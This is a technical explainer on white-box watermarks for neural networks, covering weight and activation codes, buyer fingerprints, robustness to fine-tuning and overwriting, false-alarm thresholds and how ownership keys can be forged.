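Training may not reach a good setting even when one exists. When Li, Tondi and Barni embedded 1,024 bits in 576 averages using the 2017 sigmoid, 7.32% of the bits were wrong and the test error was 12.11%. They then multiplied each product by 10 inside the sigmoid, which is equivalent to making the key's entries ten times larger. All the bits were then correct, and the test error fell to 8.90%, close to the unmarked network's 8.73%.

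Gardner's margins suggest why. If the smallest product is at most 0.075 times the length of *w*, then *w* needs a length of about 67 for every product to reach 5, but both the task and the usual penalty on large weights tend to keep *w* shorter. With the factor of 10, a length of about 7 is enough.

Uchida and colleagues also tried to do without training. They took the averages *w*<sub>0</sub> of a finished network and looked for a nearby *w* that held the message, by minimising

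½ ‖*w* − *w*<sub>0</sub>‖² + λ *E*<sub>R</sub>(*w*)

The first term penalises the distance from the original averages, and the task loss plays no part. The length of the shift in this table follows from their figures for the first term:

| λ | Length of the shift | Test error | Bit error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8.04% | 53.1% |
| 1 | 0.61 | 8.52% | 32.4% |
| 10 | 1.82 | 10.57% | 0% |
| 100 | 4.00 | 13.00% | 0% |

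They concluded that direct editing doesn't work, because the only settings without bit errors raised the test error to 10.57% or more. But the gap between λ = 1 and λ = 10 is wide. If the original *w* had a length of about 2, the smallest shift that makes 256 bits readable is about 0.9, half the shift at λ = 10. Interpolating between the rows gives a test error of around 9% for that shift. An owner might have got a readable mark by losing about one percentage point of accuracy, but with no margin.

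The trained mark's *w* was at least 5 long and did not measurably reduce accuracy, so the length of the shift cannot explain the damage. The simplest way to change the averages is to add the same shift to every filter. All 64 outputs then change in the same direction, and the next layer receives a disturbance it was never trained to handle. During training, by contrast, the weights of later layers and the differences between filters can adjust to the mark. Overparameterisation helps the owner mainly because so many other weights can compensate.

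### The same room is open to others

A thief has the same freedom to move the weights, and can retrain the network until it recovers from whatever the movement disturbed.

The owner's advantage is the secret key. A thief who shifts *w* in a random direction changes each product by a random amount, typically about the length of the shift. With margins of 7.6, a random shift of length 7.6 flips only about 16% of the bits, even though it is nearly four times as long as the unmarked *w*. Random changes that large would ruin the network unless the thief retrained it.

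A thief can move the weights more systematically by embedding a second message. If the thief embeds 256 bits with a different random key, as strongly as the owner did, the resulting shift is nearly perpendicular to each row of the owner's key, but the small overlaps change the owner's products by roughly √(*T*/*M*) of their margin. That is two-thirds of the margin with 576 averages and one-third with 2,304. Uchida and colleagues found that a second 256-bit mark flipped 30.9% of the first mark's bits in the smallest layer, 8.6% in the middle one and 0.4% in the largest. This steep fall with layer size matches the geometry, but 30.9% is well above the roughly 7% that equally strong marks should produce, perhaps because nothing maintained the owner's margins during the second training.

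Yao and colleagues point out that a thief can also raise the strength λ at will, beyond what the owner used. Their own scheme uses a hash to select the weights for each mark, so that two marks share few weights. They assume that the thief has limited computing power, since anyone with enough to train a comparable network from scratch would not need to steal one. Under that assumption, a mark is strong enough if erasing it costs about as much as the network is worth.

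### Stripes instead of signs

The 2017 code reads each bit from the sign of a product. Li, Tondi and Barni replaced this rule with dither modulation, a technique from image watermarking. It divides the number line into narrow stripes that alternately stand for 0 and 1, and reads each bit from the stripe that contains the product. The full name is spread-transform dither modulation because the products still come from a random key that spreads each bit over all the averages.

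Under the stripe rule, a stripe that reads as the wanted bit is always close by. With the researchers' settings, each stripe is about 0.31 wide. Suppose a product is 2.05, which reads as 1, and the owner wants a 0. The product only has to rise by 0.15, to the edge of the next stripe, whereas under the sign rule it would have to fall by 2.05.

Stripes have hard edges, so training needs a smooth substitute, as it did for the sign. The researchers replaced the sigmoid σ(*z*) with

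θ(*z*) = σ(α sin β*z*)

A larger β makes the stripes narrower, and a larger α makes their edges sharper. They set both to 10. With β = 30 the method failed, getting 48% of the bits wrong, presumably because the stripes were too narrow for training to settle in the right ones.

A bit can now be correct in many separate stripes instead of a single half-space, so Cover's limit no longer applies. The comparison of the two codes below uses the wide residual network on CIFAR-10, which had a test error of 8.73% without a mark. The sign code had the steeper sigmoid, which makes the comparison fair.

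| Averaged weights | Bits | Sign code: test error, wrong bits | Stripe code: test error, wrong bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 576 | 1,024 | 8.90%, none | 7.63%, none |
| 576 | 1,200 | 8.05%, 15.67% | 7.96%, none |
| 1,152 | 2,400 | 8.22%, 12.46% | 8.22%, none |
| 2,304 | 4,800 | 8.25%, 11.88% | 8.65%, none |
| All three layers | 7,168 | 9.97%, none | 8.31%, none |
| All three layers | 8,400 | 9.75%, 13.10% | 8.19%, none |

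The gain in payload is clear, but the gain in accuracy is convincing only for messages spread over three layers, where the gap is more than 1.5 percentage points. Elsewhere the test errors vary by half a point or more with no relation to the payload, so a marked network that beats the unmarked one probably does so by chance.

Stripes have a limit too. According to Li and colleagues' survey, when a 2,048-bit message was stored in 576 averages, 5% of the bits were wrong with stripes and 28% with signs. Narrow stripes should also make each bit more fragile, because a small change can push a product into the next stripe. The difference was small in the tests. With 70% of the layer's weights set to zero at random, 6.64% of the striped bits and none of the signed ones were wrong, but by then the networks misclassified more than a fifth of the test images.

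### Bits in the weights that matter most

In *Watermarking Deep Neural Networks with Greedy Residuals*, Liu, Weng and Zhu (2021) write the message into a few important weights rather than exploiting spare room. They reason that a thief cannot change those weights much without harming the network.

*Rethinking White-Box Watermarks on Deep Learning Models under Neural Structural Obfuscation* (Yan, Pan and colleagues, 2023) describes how a verifier reads one kind of weight watermark. The verifier flattens the chosen layer's weights, averages neighbouring ones and arranges the results in rows, one for each bit. From each row, it keeps a fixed share of the numbers, choosing those with the largest absolute values, and averages them. The sign of that average gives the bit. For example, if a row is (0.4, −0.1, 0.05, −0.3) and the share is one half, the verifier keeps 0.4 and −0.3. Their average is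 0.05, which is positive, so the bit is 1.

The payload in bits equals the number of rows, so a longer message leaves fewer weights for each bit. Yan and colleagues reproduced the scheme with a share of one half in the first convolution layer of a ResNet-18, an image classifier, which they trained on Caltech-256, a set of photographs in about 256 categories. The trained network had 55.05% accuracy, and they read the message from it without error. They gave no accuracy for an unmarked network, so their result confirms that the code works but doesn't show how it affects accuracy.

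The scheme has no secret key matrix that a forger could fit to the network, but a thief who knows the method also knows which weights to attack. Yao and colleagues report that the scheme resists forging but fails when someone embeds a strong enough second watermark.

### Telling buyers apart

A separate message for each buyer identifies a single leaker, but buyers can collude. If several of them average the weights of their copies, the averaged network will probably still work, because all the copies come from one network, but the averaging also mixes their messages.

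*DeepMarks* uses a code that gives each buyer's copy a different mark, which Chen and colleagues call a fingerprint. In the simplest version, every buyer gets a pattern perpendicular to all the others. This requires as many dimensions as there are buyers, and when *K* buyers average their copies, each of their patterns shrinks to 1/*K* of its strength.

The better version uses an anti-collusion code, whose messages overlap in a planned way. Bits that all the colluders share survive averaging, and the design ensures that each small group of buyers shares a different set of 1s. In an example with seven buyers, these are the messages of buyers 6 and 7:

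buyer 6: 1 1 0 0 1 1 0
buyer 7: 1 1 1 0 0 0 1

Embedding turns every 1 into +1 and every 0 into −1. When the two buyers average their copies, the owner reads

1, 1, 0, −1, 0, 0, 0

A threshold of 0.85 turns this into 1 1 0 0 0 0 0, which has a 1 only where both messages do. No other pair among the seven buyers gives the same result, so the owner knows who colluded.

The codes come from balanced incomplete block designs, which pick groups of *k* items out of *v* so that every two items appear together in exactly one group. Each group becomes one buyer's message, with zeros at the group's positions and ones elsewhere. A code of *v* bits serves *v*(*v* − 1) / (*k*(*k* − 1)) buyers and identifies up to *k* − 1 colluders.

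Chen and colleagues tested the design with *v* = 31 and *k* = 6, which serves 31 buyers. They simulated 10,000 collusions for each group size. When five or fewer buyers colluded, the owner identified every colluder and accused no innocent buyers. With larger groups, the owner missed colluders and accused innocent buyers, and the detection rate eventually fell to about 19%.

The mark did not reduce accuracy. The CIFAR-10 network scored 91.85% before fine-tuning, 91.99% after fine-tuning without a mark and 92.03% after the same fine-tuning with one. But protecting against five colluders takes 31 bits, while five would be enough if no buyers colluded. By the same formula, about 1,000 buyers would need around 180 bits instead of ten, though 180 bits still fit easily in 576 averages.

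### Spending bits on error correction

An error-correcting code adds check bits, computed from the message, that make it possible to find and correct errors when the watermark is read. Uchida and colleagues suggested a BCH code, a standard type, after they pruned 80% of the marked layer's weights and found two of 256 bits wrong. A 255-bit BCH code that corrects two errors leaves 239 bits for the message, while one that corrects 18 errors, or 7% of the bits, leaves 131.

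When a second watermark has flipped 30.9% of the bits at random, the information-theoretic limit is about 28 reliable bits in 256 positions, whatever code is used.

Check bits also reduce the margin of each message bit. If the total shift is fixed and the owner writes each bit five times, each copy has 45% of the margin that a single copy would have. If random changes to the weights would flip the single copy 2.3% of the time, they flip each weaker copy 19% of the time, and a majority vote among the five is wrong 4.8% of the time. Plain repetition therefore raises the error rate, because the random key already spreads every bit over all the weights. BCH codes use their extra positions more efficiently, but the owner should still count every check bit as part of *T*.

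Error correction is most useful when the verifier doesn't know the message in advance, for instance when the message names a buyer. An ownership claim can tolerate many wrong bits, because the owner has the message on file.

### A chaotic sequence instead of bits

A scheme from December 2025 does without a message. In *Protecting Deep Neural Network Intellectual Property with Chaos-Based White-Box Watermarking*, the owner generates a sequence with the logistic map,

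*x*<sub>*n*+1</sub> = *r* *x*<sub>*n*</sub> (1 − *x*<sub>*n*</sub>)

using *r* = 3.9 and a starting value of 0.5. The sequence begins 0.5, 0.975, 0.095, 0.335 and never settles down. The owner multiplies it by a small number ε, here 0.01, adds one value to each weight of a chosen layer and then fine-tunes the network to repair any damage. This is direct editing followed by training. Accuracy went from 73.26% to 72.79% on CIFAR-10 and from 99.45% to 99.57% on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Both changes are small enough to be chance.

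To check a suspect network, the verifier subtracts a reference copy's weights from the suspect's weights and searches for the starting point and the values of *r* and ε that best reproduce the difference. The paper's formula uses the marked network as the reference. That would cancel the mark in a stolen copy, so the check seems to make sense only with an unmarked reference.

A more serious problem is that the fine-tuning experiment is weak evidence that the search found the mark at all. After fine-tuning the marked MNIST network, the researchers recovered *r* = 3.911 and a starting value of 0.497, and counted these as a match because they are close to the originals. But chaotic sequences are useful because close parameters do not produce close sequences. By the sixteenth value the original sequence is at 0.41 and the recovered one at 0.86, and after that the two are largely unrelated. A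 layer has thousands of weights, so the recovered sequence fails to match almost all of them.

### Choosing a code

| Code | What carries the mark | Payload shown | Accuracy, unmarked and marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of random sums | All averaged weights of a layer | 1,024 bits in 576 averages | 91.27%, 91.10% |
| Stripes (dither modulation) | The same sums | 1,200 bits in 576 averages | 91.27%, 92.04% |
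| Greedy residuals | The largest weights in each row | One bit per row | Marked only: 55.05%, on Caltech-256 |
| Anti-collusion code | Random sums, with planned overlaps | 31 bits for 31 buyers | 91.99%, 92.03% |
| Chaotic sequence | Every weight of a layer | No message | 73.26%, 72.79% |

All the accuracies are for CIFAR-10 except the one for greedy residuals, and the networks differ, so only comparisons within a row mean anything.

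Few owners need the largest payload, because a claim of ownership works with 256 bits or fewer, and the sign code holds that many with a wide margin. Stripes are useful when the message has to be long, as with an anti-collusion code for many thousands of buyers. For a message of fixed length, using a larger layer helps more than improving the code. Moving 256 bits from a layer with 576 averages to one with 2,304 raises the best possible margin from 1.14 to 2.8 times the length of *w*. But the larger layers in these networks are further from the input, where later fine-tuning is more likely to change the weights.

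## Writing bits into the distribution of activations

All the codes described so far put their bits in the weights. *DeepSigns*, by Rouhani, Chen and Koushanfar, instead puts them in the average activations that a chosen class of ordinary inputs produces in one layer. The key matrix and the embedding loss are nearly the same as in the 2017 method, but the key now multiplies these average activations, which exist only while the network is running.

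### Classes as clouds of activations

Rouhani and colleagues marked the second-to-last layer of each network they tested. In their classifier for handwritten digits, this layer has 512 neurons, so each image produces 512 activations, which together define a point in 512-dimensional space. Images of the same digit tend to produce nearby points because the last layer classifies each image using only these activations.

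A probability density describes where such points fall. It is high where points are common and low where they are rare. The most familiar density is the Gaussian, or bell curve, which peaks at its centre and falls off on every side. A single bell curve describes ten digits poorly, since the points crowd around ten different places. A Gaussian mixture adds up several bell curves, each with its own centre μ<sub>*i*</sub>, spread *S<sub>i</sub>* and share π<sub>*i*</sub> of the points:

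*p*(*f*) = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> π<sub>*i*</sub> *N*(*f*; μ<sub>*i*</sub>, *S<sub>i</sub>*)

DeepSigns uses one bell curve for each class, so the centre of a class is approximately the average of its images' activations. Only the centres carry bits.

### Gathering the classes and moving the centres

The owner picks one or more classes as carriers, chooses *N* bits for each, and fills a key matrix *X* with random draws from a standard normal distribution. Two terms then join the task loss, either during the original training or during fine-tuning:

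total loss = task loss + λ<sub>1</sub> *L*<sub>1</sub> + λ<sub>2</sub> *L*<sub>2</sub>

The term *L*<sub>1</sub> gathers each class around its centre. For an image *x* of class *c* with activations *f*(*x*), it is

*L*<sub>1</sub> = ‖μ<sub>*c*</sub> − *f*(*x*)‖² − Σ<sub>*i*≠*c*</sub> ‖μ<sub>*i*</sub> − *f*(*x*)‖²

The first part falls as the activations approach the centre of their own class, and the second falls as they move away from the centres of the other classes.

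The term *L*<sub>2</sub> writes the message. For bit *j* of carrier class *k*, the key multiplies the centre, and the sigmoid of the product enters the loss:

*y<sub>kj</sub>* = σ(Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *X<sub>ji</sub>* μ<sub>*ki*</sub>)

*L*<sub>2</sub> = −Σ<sub>*k*</sub> Σ<sub>*j*</sub> [ *b<sub>kj</sub>* log *y<sub>kj</sub>* + (1 − *b<sub>kj</sub>*) log(1 − *y<sub>kj</sub>*) ]

This is Uchida's cross-entropy loss applied to a class centre instead of the averaged filters. The gradient for each bit again lies along that bit's row of the key, scaled by the bit's remaining error.

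Training adjusts the centres alongside the weights. *L*<sub>2</sub> contains no weights, so it moves a centre until decoding it with the key gives the right bits, and *L*<sub>1</sub> moves the activations of that class towards the centre. If λ<sub>1</sub> is too small, the activations stay too far from the centre, and a verifier who averages them reads wrong bits even though *L*<sub>2</sub> is close to zero. If λ<sub>1</sub> is too large, the network groups its activations tightly but loses accuracy. Rouhani and colleagues set both multipliers to 0.01 in their experiments.

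As written, *L*<sub>1</sub> has no minimum. With ten classes, it adds one squared distance and subtracts nine, so training can always lower it by moving the activations further from every centre, including their own. The small multiplier and the limited length of training presumably prevent this. Li and colleagues give a different version in their survey, in which the second part pushes the carrier centres away from the other centres and does not involve individual images.

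The estimate √(*T*/2*M*) from the weight watermark also applies to a centre. With 512 activations, the smallest shift that makes four bits readable is about 6% of the centre's length, while 128 bits need about 35%. A 35% shift is harder to make because the class must stay separate from neighbouring classes.

### Reading the bits from ordinary images

The verifier needs the key matrix, a set of images from the carrier classes and a working copy of the suspect network.

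1. Run the images through the network. Rouhani and colleagues used 1% of the training data, which is 500 images for CIFAR-10.
2. Record the activations of the marked layer for each image.
3. Average them separately for each carrier class.
4. Multiply each average by the key matrix, and read 1 where the product is positive and 0 where it is negative.
5. Compare the result with the message and count the wrong bits.

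Averaging matters because a single image can give the wrong answer. Suppose the layer has three neurons and one row of the key is (1, −1, 0.5):

| | Activations | Product | Reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 0.9, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Image 2 | 0.5, 0.8, 0.2 | −0.20 | 0 |
| Image 3 | 1.0, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Average | 0.8, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.55 | 1 |

With 500 images of one class, the random error of the average is only about 1/22 of the variation between single images.

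This procedure uses secret inputs, as a trigger-set watermark does, but they are unaltered images with their true labels, and the network classifies them correctly. Someone who sees only the outputs notices nothing unusual, because the message appears only inside the network. An expert should run the images personally, since an operator asked to report the activations could report false ones.

DeepSigns also includes a separate trigger-set watermark in the output layer. The owner trains the network to give planted labels to about 20 randomly generated images. This watermark shows only whether the network is marked.

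### What the first tests showed

Rouhani and colleagues fine-tuned each of three networks on its original training data, without the two extra terms, using the final learning rate from training. They read every message without error before fine-tuning and after 50, 100 and 200 more passes through the data.

| Network | Bits | Accuracy, unmarked | Accuracy, marked | Accuracy after 200 more passes |
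|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 4 | 98.54% | 98.13% | 98.18% |
| Small convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 4 | 78.47% | 80.70% | 59.86% |
| Wide residual, CIFAR-10 | 128 | 91.42% | 92.02% | 91.80% |

Only the wide residual network provides strong evidence in this table. The two small networks carry four-bit messages, which an unrelated network would match one time in sixteen, so they show that the method works but could not support an ownership claim. Fine-tuning also ruined the small convolutional network, so a thief would have no use for it.

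The watermark raised that network's accuracy by more than two points, which is too much to be chance on 10,000 test images. Rouhani and colleagues suggest that the extra loss terms reduced overfitting. The unmarked network was also weak. In *DICTION*, Bellafqira and Coatrieux (2022) used the same layout and reached 86.81% without a watermark and 86.02% with a 256-bit DeepSigns mark.

Rouhani and colleagues also pruned the networks and retrained the remaining weights. They report that the message survived pruning of up to 90% on MNIST and 99% on CIFAR-10, although elsewhere they give 80% as the limit for the wide residual network. Embedding a second watermark in the same layer, with a different key, message and images, caused no errors in any of the three networks.

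They did not run the activation check on independently trained, unmarked networks. *SoK*, the comparison of eleven schemes, later ran it with 100 random keys on 30 unmarked networks for CIFAR-10 and 20 for ImageNet. To keep false alarms at 5%, a verifier of a 100-bit mark would have to require at least 53% of the bits to match on CIFAR-10 and 59% on ImageNet. Matches in unmarked networks therefore stay close to one half, as expected.

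### Weights or activations as the carrier

Rouhani and colleagues give three reasons for preferring activations. Weights are fixed once training ends, which they argue limits how much a network can hold, whereas activations depend on both the network and its input. A mark in the activations should also better withstand the embedding of a second watermark. Finally, it leaves no visible trace in the weight histogram, though finer statistical tests might still detect it.

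The measured payloads contradict the first reason. DeepSigns held up to 64 bits in the MNIST network and 128 in each CIFAR-10 network before errors appeared. Li and colleagues call this payload "quite limited" and report that the 2017 method held 4,096 bits without error in the largest layer of a wide residual network.

This low limit seems to come from training, which has to shift the average activations of thousands of different images while keeping the network able to tell their classes apart. The number of activations would allow a longer message. By Cover's count, one centre with 512 freely adjustable numbers could hold about 1,024 bits. Most networks replace negative activations with zero, so the numbers in a centre cannot be negative. This adds 512 conditions to those of the message and lowers the limit from two bits per number to one, or 512 bits in all, which is still four times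 what DeepSigns achieved. Rouhani and colleagues suggest widening the layer when a longer message lowers accuracy too much, and they note that an ownership claim needs few bits anyway.

Rouhani and colleagues have better evidence on overwriting, but they chose a comparison that favours their scheme. They compare DeepSigns, which had no errors, with weight watermarks that had error rates of 30.9% to 52.7%. The 30.9% is the 2017 figure for the smallest layer, and the same attack flipped only 0.4% of the bits in the largest layer. A large layer therefore gives a weight watermark much of the protection that they attribute to activations.

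Watermarking activations also has practical drawbacks. The owner of a weight watermark has to keep a matrix and a message, while the owner of an activation watermark also has to keep images from the training data, possibly for years. If the law or a contract requires the owner to delete that data, the owner loses part of the key. Someone can also reorder the layer's neurons so that the key multiplies the wrong numbers. The 2017 method avoids this problem by averaging over the filters.

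This method can also lower accuracy more than other schemes do. In *SoK*, embedding the mark in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet reduced it by more than three percentage points, compared with about one point for the other schemes. One plausible cause is the term that separates the classes. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so the term has to keep each image's activations away from 999 other centres, instead of nine in a ten-class dataset. The original tests used small networks, so they could not have revealed such a problem.

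If the owner can choose either carrier, weights are better for a long message or a network with many classes. The argument for activations is that watermarks in them resist overwriting, which DeepSigns demonstrated only for short messages.

### Bits in the gradients of the input

In 2021, *Don't Forget to Sign the Gradients!* by Aramoon, Chen and Qu introduced GradSigns, which moved the bits to input gradients. This made it possible to read a multi-bit message without access to the network's internals. An input gradient measures how much the task loss would rise or fall if one value in the image, such as the red level of one pixel, increased slightly.

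The owner secretly picks a class and a set of positions in the image, then averages the gradient at each position over ordinary images of that class. The owner multiplies these averages by a key matrix with entries between −1 and 1, and the signs of the products give the bits. The embedding loss is again cross-entropy. The method relies on large networks having many possible boundaries between classes that give about the same accuracy. The gradient at an image depends on the direction of the nearby boundary, so training can find a boundary whose gradients hold the message.

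A verifier who has the network can compute the gradients exactly. Through an interface, the verifier estimates them by changing one value at a time:

gradient at position *c* ≈ [ loss(*x* with position *c* raised by *h*) − loss(*x*) ] / *h*

The step *h* is normally 0.0001. Each image requires one query per position plus one for the unaltered image. A 64-bit mark on CIFAR-10 uses 384 positions and at least 50 images, so it requires at least 19,250 queries. The interface must return the network's probabilities, because the verifier cannot compute the loss from the winning label alone.

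Aramoon and colleagues embedded messages of 16, 32 and 64 bits in three image classifiers. Accuracy fell by 0.7 to 1.1 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 0.4 to 0.8 on photographs of house numbers. For CIFAR-10, they took the accuracy of the unmarked network from an earlier publication. On a face data set, accuracy fell by one point with 64 bits and not at all with shorter messages. They accept a 64-bit mark if at least 44 bits match, and an unmarked network would match that many by chance less than 0.3% of the time. After they reduced the weights to eight-bit integers, at most two of the 64 bits were wrong. After fine-tuning with images altered to fool the network, at most five were wrong.

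An operator could round the probabilities to hide small differences, but the researchers still recovered the message from probabilities rounded to one decimal place by taking larger steps. GradSigns is therefore useful when a trigger-set watermark would hold too little information, provided the owner can make enough queries. Its payload is no larger than that of DeepSigns.

### A learned reader and images of noise

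Bellafqira and Coatrieux still hid the bits in the activations but replaced both the images and the key matrix. Their scheme, DICTION, uses noise images whose pixel values are drawn from a normal distribution. The owner stores only the mean and standard deviation, and can generate as many new images as needed.

A small neural network with three layers takes the place of the key matrix. The owner trains this reader and the marked network at the same time. If *R* is the reader, *f′* the marked network's activations, *f* those of the original network, and *d* the cross-entropy, the watermark term for a noise image *u* is

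*d*(*R*(*f′*(*u*)), *b*) + *d*(*R*(*f*(*u*)), *b*<sub>r</sub>)

The first part trains the reader to return the owner's message *b* from the marked network. The second part trains it to return an unrelated random message *b*<sub>r</sub> from the original network. Without the second part, the reader could learn to ignore its input and always return *b*.

Bellafqira and Coatrieux embedded 256 bits in four networks and compared DICTION with their own implementation of DeepSigns, which put 128 bits in each of two classes. DICTION had no wrong bits in any network, before or after the attacks, and changed accuracy by between −0.19 and +0.30 percentage points. These are the shares of wrong bits for DeepSigns:

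| Network | Before any attack | After 150 passes of fine-tuning | After a second 256-bit mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0% | 51.6% | 42.7% |
| Small convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 0% | 40.3% | 36.7% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0% | 36.3% | 9.4% |
| LeNet, MNIST | 12.5% | 54.3% | 47.7% |

LeNet has errors before any attack because its marked layer has only 64 activations, so 128 bits per centre is exactly Cover's limit of two bits per activation.

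The other errors may not refute the original results, because the test was harder in several ways. The message was twice as long as the longest in the original tests of fine-tuning, and the fine-tuning began at ten times the final learning rate of training. Bellafqira and Coatrieux also applied the watermark term only to the 1% of the data that served as the key, because they found the original description unclear on this point. The key images then have to produce different activations from other images of the same class, and ordinary fine-tuning tends to remove this difference. If the owner instead shifts the activations of the whole class, as the formula for *L*<sub>1</sub> implies, the mark may last longer. The results do show that it isn't safe to assume a long DeepSigns message is as durable as a short one.

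In DICTION, a message embedded with noise images survived fine-tuning. This is surprising because Li and colleagues had argued that inputs unlike the network's normal ones reduce accuracy less but make the mark easier to remove by fine-tuning. Bellafqira and Coatrieux attribute the result to the endless supply of noise images, which lets the network and the reader fit the message to the whole noise distribution rather than to a few fixed images.

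The learned reader makes the watermark weaker evidence of ownership. In Uchida's scheme, the owner fixes the key before training, so a match is unlikely to be a coincidence. DICTION trains the reader to return the owner's message, and anyone could train a similar reader to return their own message from somebody else's network. The random-message term rules out a match only for the one network used in that term. An owner would therefore have to prove when the reader was made.

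### Internal states of spiking networks

*MeMark* (Riaño, Abad and colleagues, 2026) needs neither a matrix nor a learned reader, but it works only in spiking neural networks. Each neuron in these networks adds incoming pulses to an internal value called its membrane potential, which decays over time. When the potential reaches a threshold, the neuron sends out a pulse and resets.

MeMark assigns each bit to one neuron at one moment, both chosen at random and kept secret. When the owner presents a secret input, the potential should be at or above the neuron's threshold for a 1 and below it for a 0. With *v* for the potential just before the neuron fires, *v*<sub>th</sub> for the threshold and τ for a scale factor, the embedding loss applies the usual cross-entropy to

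*y* = σ((*v* − *v*<sub>th</sub>) / τ)

Training needs this continuous distance because a pulse does not show how far the potential is from the threshold. Training on the pulses themselves left about half the bits wrong. Each bit depends on a single value, as in the direct key design of 2017, so MeMark loses the protection of averaging, but the owner stores only the secret input, the message and a list of positions.

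The largest test used SpikeGPT, a language model with 215.4 million parameters. Riaño and colleagues made 20 copies, each with its own 64-bit message, and read between 55 and 62 bits correctly from each. All 20 passed a fixed threshold of 51 matching bits, while none of 30,000 random keys did. After 200 steps of fine-tuning, the copies still matched on 53 to 61 bits. Replacing the output layer, as people often do to reuse a released network for a new task, changed no bits. Pruning 90% of the weights changed none either, but it raised the model's loss from about 5 to 46, which made the model useless.

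They also put versions of four schemes into the same small spiking language model, with 32 bits each and the same training budget where the method allowed it:

| Scheme | Carrier | Wrong bits | Loss of the marked model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uchida and colleagues | Weights | 9.4% | 2.413 |
| DeepSigns | Average activations | 0% | 2.447 |
| DICTION | Activations, learned reader | 0% | 2.428 |
| MeMark | Membrane potentials | 0% | 2.413 |

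The losses differ only slightly. The three wrong bits in the weight watermark probably result from the short training budget, since the same method has stored far longer messages without error elsewhere.

In the same test, the researchers read the DeepSigns mark with data they had not used for embedding, and only 12.5% of the bits were wrong. An owner who has lost the original images could therefore probably use similar ones, but this also means that the images add little secrecy and the key matrix has to provide most of it. With unrelated inputs, the bits read by DICTION matched 57.5% of the message, and those read by MeMark matched 51.6%, which is close to chance. MeMark's key for SpikeGPT takes up about 1.6 kilobytes, while the learned reader for the small model needs 917,504 weights, or about 3.5 megabytes, to recover 32 bits.

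## Reading the mark and defending the claim of ownership

Suppose an expert applies an owner's key to a suspect network and finds that 180 of 256 bits match. A court needs to know how often an unrelated network would match that well by chance. It also needs to know whether the claimant could have made up the key after seeing the network, which cannot be determined from the number of matching bits.

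### How many matches are enough

Suppose the owner drew the key matrix *X* from a standard normal distribution, without any reference to the suspect network. Each bit is the sign of one key row's product with the list of averaged weights *w*. Whatever those weights are, the product follows a bell curve centred on zero, so it is positive half the time. The rows of the key are independent, and so are the bits. In an unmarked network, the number of matches therefore follows the binomial law, like the number of heads in a series of fair coin tosses:

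P(at least *m* matches out of *n*) = 2<sup>−*n*</sup> Σ<sub>*k*=*m*</sub><sup>*n*</sup> C(*n*, *k*)

For 256 bits, the mean is 128 and the standard deviation is √256 / 2 = 8.

| Matches required | Share of the bits | Chance that an unrelated network passes |
|---|---|---|
| 144 | 56.3% | 2.6% |
| 167 | 65.2% | 0.6 in a million |
| 176 | 68.8% | 0.9 in a billion |
| 227 | 88.7% | Less than 1 in 2<sup>128</sup> |

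For a 256-bit mark, the lowest number of matching bits that keeps the false alarm rate below one in a million is 167, nearly five standard deviations above the mean. A damaged mark can therefore have 89 wrong bits and still pass. Shorter marks tolerate far fewer errors. A 32-bit mark needs 30 matches to meet the same limit, so it can have only two wrong bits.

### When the coin-toss rule fails

The rule depends on the key being random. In the 2017 direct key design, each bit is the sign of one averaged weight. If 60% of those averages are positive in an unrelated network, a message of all ones will match about 154 bits instead of 128. The chance of reaching 167 matches then rises from less than one in a million to about 5%.

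Li and Shen (2025), in *Robust and Hard-to-Remove GNN Watermarking via Topological Invariant Perception*, measured a similar failure. Their scheme marks graph neural networks, which process data made of linked points, such as molecules. Each of the mark's 128 bits records whether a secret graph is well connected, and the verifier reads the bits from the network's answers. With carefully built graphs, about half the bits were ones, and no false alarm occurred in ten million trials at a threshold of 94 matching bits. With graphs from a simpler random method, 79% of the bits were ones, and unmarked networks passed the same threshold 8.4% of the time.

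Activation watermarks can break the rule in another way. DeepSigns applies one key matrix to the average activations of every carrier class, and in an unmarked network those averages may be similar. If an owner writes the same 128-bit message into two classes with nearly identical averages, the 256 comparisons are in effect 128 comparisons counted twice. An unrelated network then reaches 167 matches about once in 3,900 tries. No such calculation is possible for a learned reader such as DICTION's, because its training may have biased it towards the owner's message.

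In these cases the owner has to apply the key to many unmarked networks and set the threshold from the results. The number of networks limits how low a false alarm rate the owner can claim. The few dozen in the *SoK* comparison were enough to set a threshold for a 5% rate, but too few to establish a rate of one in a million.

In *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compare three ways for a judge to set the threshold, the score above which a network counts as stolen. Using the highest score among independently trained networks gives a low threshold, which catches stolen copies but may also flag an innocent network. Using the lowest score among deliberately stolen copies gives a high threshold, which a thief can evade more easily. Averaging the scores of both groups gives a threshold in between. The judge must use the same method for everyone and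 choose it before anyone makes a claim.

Trying many keys also raises the false alarm rate. If a developer has given 1,000 buyers different keys and tests every key on one leaked network, the chance of at least one false alarm is up to 1,000 times higher than for a single key. Requiring 176 matches instead of 167 brings the overall false alarm rate back to about one in a million. This correction is small, but it depends on the owner reporting every key tried. A dishonest claimant can try 1.6 million random keys in private, expect one to reach 167 matches, and present only that one.

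### Making up a key that fits

A forger can make a matching key without searching for one. In the earlier two-bit example, the products before training were 0.45 and −0.45, so the layer read 1, 0. A claimant who wants the message 0, 1 flips the sign of every entry in both rows of the key. The products become −0.45 and 0.45, and the layer now reads 0, 1 even though its weights haven't changed. With 256 bits, the claimant draws a random key, reads the network once and flips the signs in the roughly 128 rows that give the wrong bit. A flipped row looks as random as the original because the normal distribution is symmetric.

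The forger can also correct the weak margins that might expose the forgery. Flipping rows leaves many products close to zero, whereas training pushed those in the 2017 network to around 7.6. The forger can make the products larger in magnitude by adding a small multiple of *w* to each row or subtracting it. If *w* has a length of 5, changing a row by 6% of its length is enough to move its product by 7.6.

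Fan, Ng and Chan (2019), in *Rethinking Deep Neural Network Ownership Verification*, forged a key for Uchida's method. They froze the weights of a marked network, chose a new 256-bit message and used the embedding loss to train the key instead of the network. After 50 seconds, or 2.5% of the time needed to train the network, all 256 forged bits read correctly. They needed no training data, and the entries of the forged key had almost the same distribution as those of the real one. Both the real and the forged mark still read perfectly after the network was fine-tuned on other image datasets, so fine-tuning does not expose a forged mark.

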